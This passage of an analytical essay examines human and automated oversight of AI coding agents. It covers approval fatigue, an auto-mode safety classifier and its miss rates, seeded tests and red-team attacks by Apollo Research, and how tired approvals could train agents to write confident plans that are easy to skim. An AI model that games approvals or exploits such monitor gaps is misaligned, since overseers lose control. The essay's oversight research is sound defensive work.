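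Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that people who stop approving each action don't necessarily stop supervising. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Users also interrupt the agent more often with experience, rising from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

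The conclusion is reasonable, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Most of these interruptions were ordinary steering. Users can also interrupt only what they notice, and a destructive command may finish in less than a second.

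It is also unclear how well people would review the high-stakes cases left to them. Kunsman, who switches to manual review on purpose, is probably more alert than a tester on the fiftieth prompt, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test anyone in Kunsman's situation. High stakes alone evidently don't make people careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, for six of seven kinds of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

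Someone also has to recognise a high-stakes session before it starts. If a routine task turns out to involve the production database, the developer will still be in auto mode. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configures auto mode never to approve messages to other people, so this safeguard doesn't depend on memory. Such rules work best for actions the software can identify reliably, such as sending an email.

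### Redesigning agents around the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw a different conclusion from reviewer fatigue. They argue that companies design agents to present information in ways that suit the agent, then expect users to supervise it while doing their own work. They say "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of the agent weakens the attention and expertise that supervision needs. They want developers to give overseers' needs the same priority as the agent's capabilities.

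They also describe how tired users' approvals could harm the agent's training. If a company trains the agent to treat each approval as a sign of good work, a tired user who approves a confident, easily skimmed plan teaches it to write more plans like that. An automated approver could have the same problem if its developers judge it by how often it agrees with users' approvals, as OpenAI partly does.

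Their proposals cover both software and working conditions. Software could have users record their own view first and let them review a complete unit of work at once instead of twenty fragments. Employers could use deliberately planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break or more training. They could also rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and avoid assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from a quick approval. Mitchell and colleagues admit that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to score well rather than review well.

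They argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions. They also doubt that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They say that nobody has demonstrated models that reliable, and that training on human preferences depends on the judgement of the same worn-out people.

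The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits Mitchell and colleagues' account of fatigue, but it isn't evidence of lasting loss of skill, since it happened within single sessions. Their evidence for lasting loss comes partly from users' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with an AI's help, a task unlike judging shell commands. They take their remedies mostly from other fields and offer them as a list to try out. They didn't test whether the combination would help someone supervise a coding agent.

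Some of the remedies also make it harder to stop harm in time. Reviewing a whole unit of work is easier than reviewing fragments, but the review comes too late if one of those fragments deleted a database. Reviewing the whole unit can still prevent harm if the agent makes its changes on a copy and a person approves the result before it replaces the original. This works well for code but doesn't work for sending emails.

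This position allows automated checks, which Mitchell and colleagues include in their list, but only for properties that don't require judgement. Auto mode goes further, because its classifier judges whether a vague request covers a particular deletion. The results from the 1,053 testers suggest that a person who sees only the text of the command makes that kind of decision badly. Mitchell and colleagues would need to show that a rested person with a list of affected files and no deadline makes it better than auto mode, which has not been tested.

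### Does supervising the approver only move the problem?

People who can't stay attentive to an agent that is nearly always right may have the same trouble supervising an automated approver that is also nearly always right. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia warns that when work has been reliable for months, employees learn that checking it rarely changes anything.

The problem gets worse for anyone who supervises an automated approver by reading the commands it passed, because fewer of them are harmful. In the invented example of a million commands, 100 are harmful, so a developer who reviews everything is looking for 1 harmful command in 10,000. If an approver catches 89 of those 100, a person who reads what it passed is looking for about 1 in 90,000.

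A shared approver also concentrates risk. When developers approve their own commands, one person's lapse affects one project, whereas a fault in auto mode's classifier can affect every customer who uses it on the same day. People who discover the fault can also exploit it repeatedly.

But a supervisor can test an automated approver as often as they like, which nobody can do with a thousand developers. Measuring how well people catch dangerous commands took 1,053 participants, each of whom could see only one planted command before growing suspicious. An organisation can run a classifier on the same 1,053 commands every night. The classifier doesn't get tired or become more alert when harmful commands become common, and a fix applies to everyone at once. So the objection holds for a supervisor who only reads logs, but it is much weaker if the supervisor runs tests.

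### What the person one level up would need

Seeded test cases can handle most of the routine supervision of an automated approver. Suppose an organisation sends the approver 300 harmless imitations of dangerous commands every week and expects it to miss 11%, or 33 of them. It decides in advance to act if the approver misses 45 or more in a week. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once a year. If the true miss rate doubled, the test would almost certainly detect the change in the first week. If it rose to 15%, the test would have about an even chance of detecting the change each week and would probably do so within a month.

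Someone other than the approver's developers should write some of these cases and keep them secret. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo tested it on a separate set Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Testing on the shared attacks alone would not have shown whether the classifier had improved in general or only learned those examples.

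Since seeded cases can't cover unforeseen dangers, the supervisor also needs a partly random sample of real commands that the approver passed. Few teams could currently draw one, because only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit their agents' actions. *Shall We Approve?* shows why the log should include what each command changed as well as its text.

The number of blocked commands doesn't show whether the blocks were correct. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of one Gusto team's sessions contained a denial and presents this as evidence that the classifier is working. But a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions if it reviewed 26 actions per session, all of them harmless. The team may be right about its classifier, but it would have to look at the denials to know.

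The organisation also has to decide what to do when a result crosses the threshold. Anthropic lets administrators switch auto mode off for everyone, which returns developers to approving commands themselves, but this is a poor response if developers catch less than the faulty approver does. For example, if a faulty update reduced the approver's catch rate from 89% to 60%, and developers performed like the testers, switching to manual approval would reduce the rate further, to about 14%.

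Better responses limit what the agent can do while the fault lasts. An administrator can add rules that forbid entire types of command, remove the agent's access to production systems, or stop unattended runs. Manual approval makes sense for the remaining risky commands if there are few enough for someone to investigate each one. Only the vendor can restore an earlier classifier or retrain the current one, so a customer also needs a way to report the fault and some assurance of a quick reply.

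The supervisor needs the authority to take these steps without first persuading anyone else. Anthropic says that auto mode's users at companies ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), so any restriction could reduce output. A supervisor whose bonus depends on output will be inclined to dismiss 46 misses in a test as a problem with the test. Mitchell and colleagues' advice to separate the overseer from whoever benefits from approval therefore applies to supervisors too, and it is easier to follow for them because an organisation needs only a few supervisors, not one for every user.
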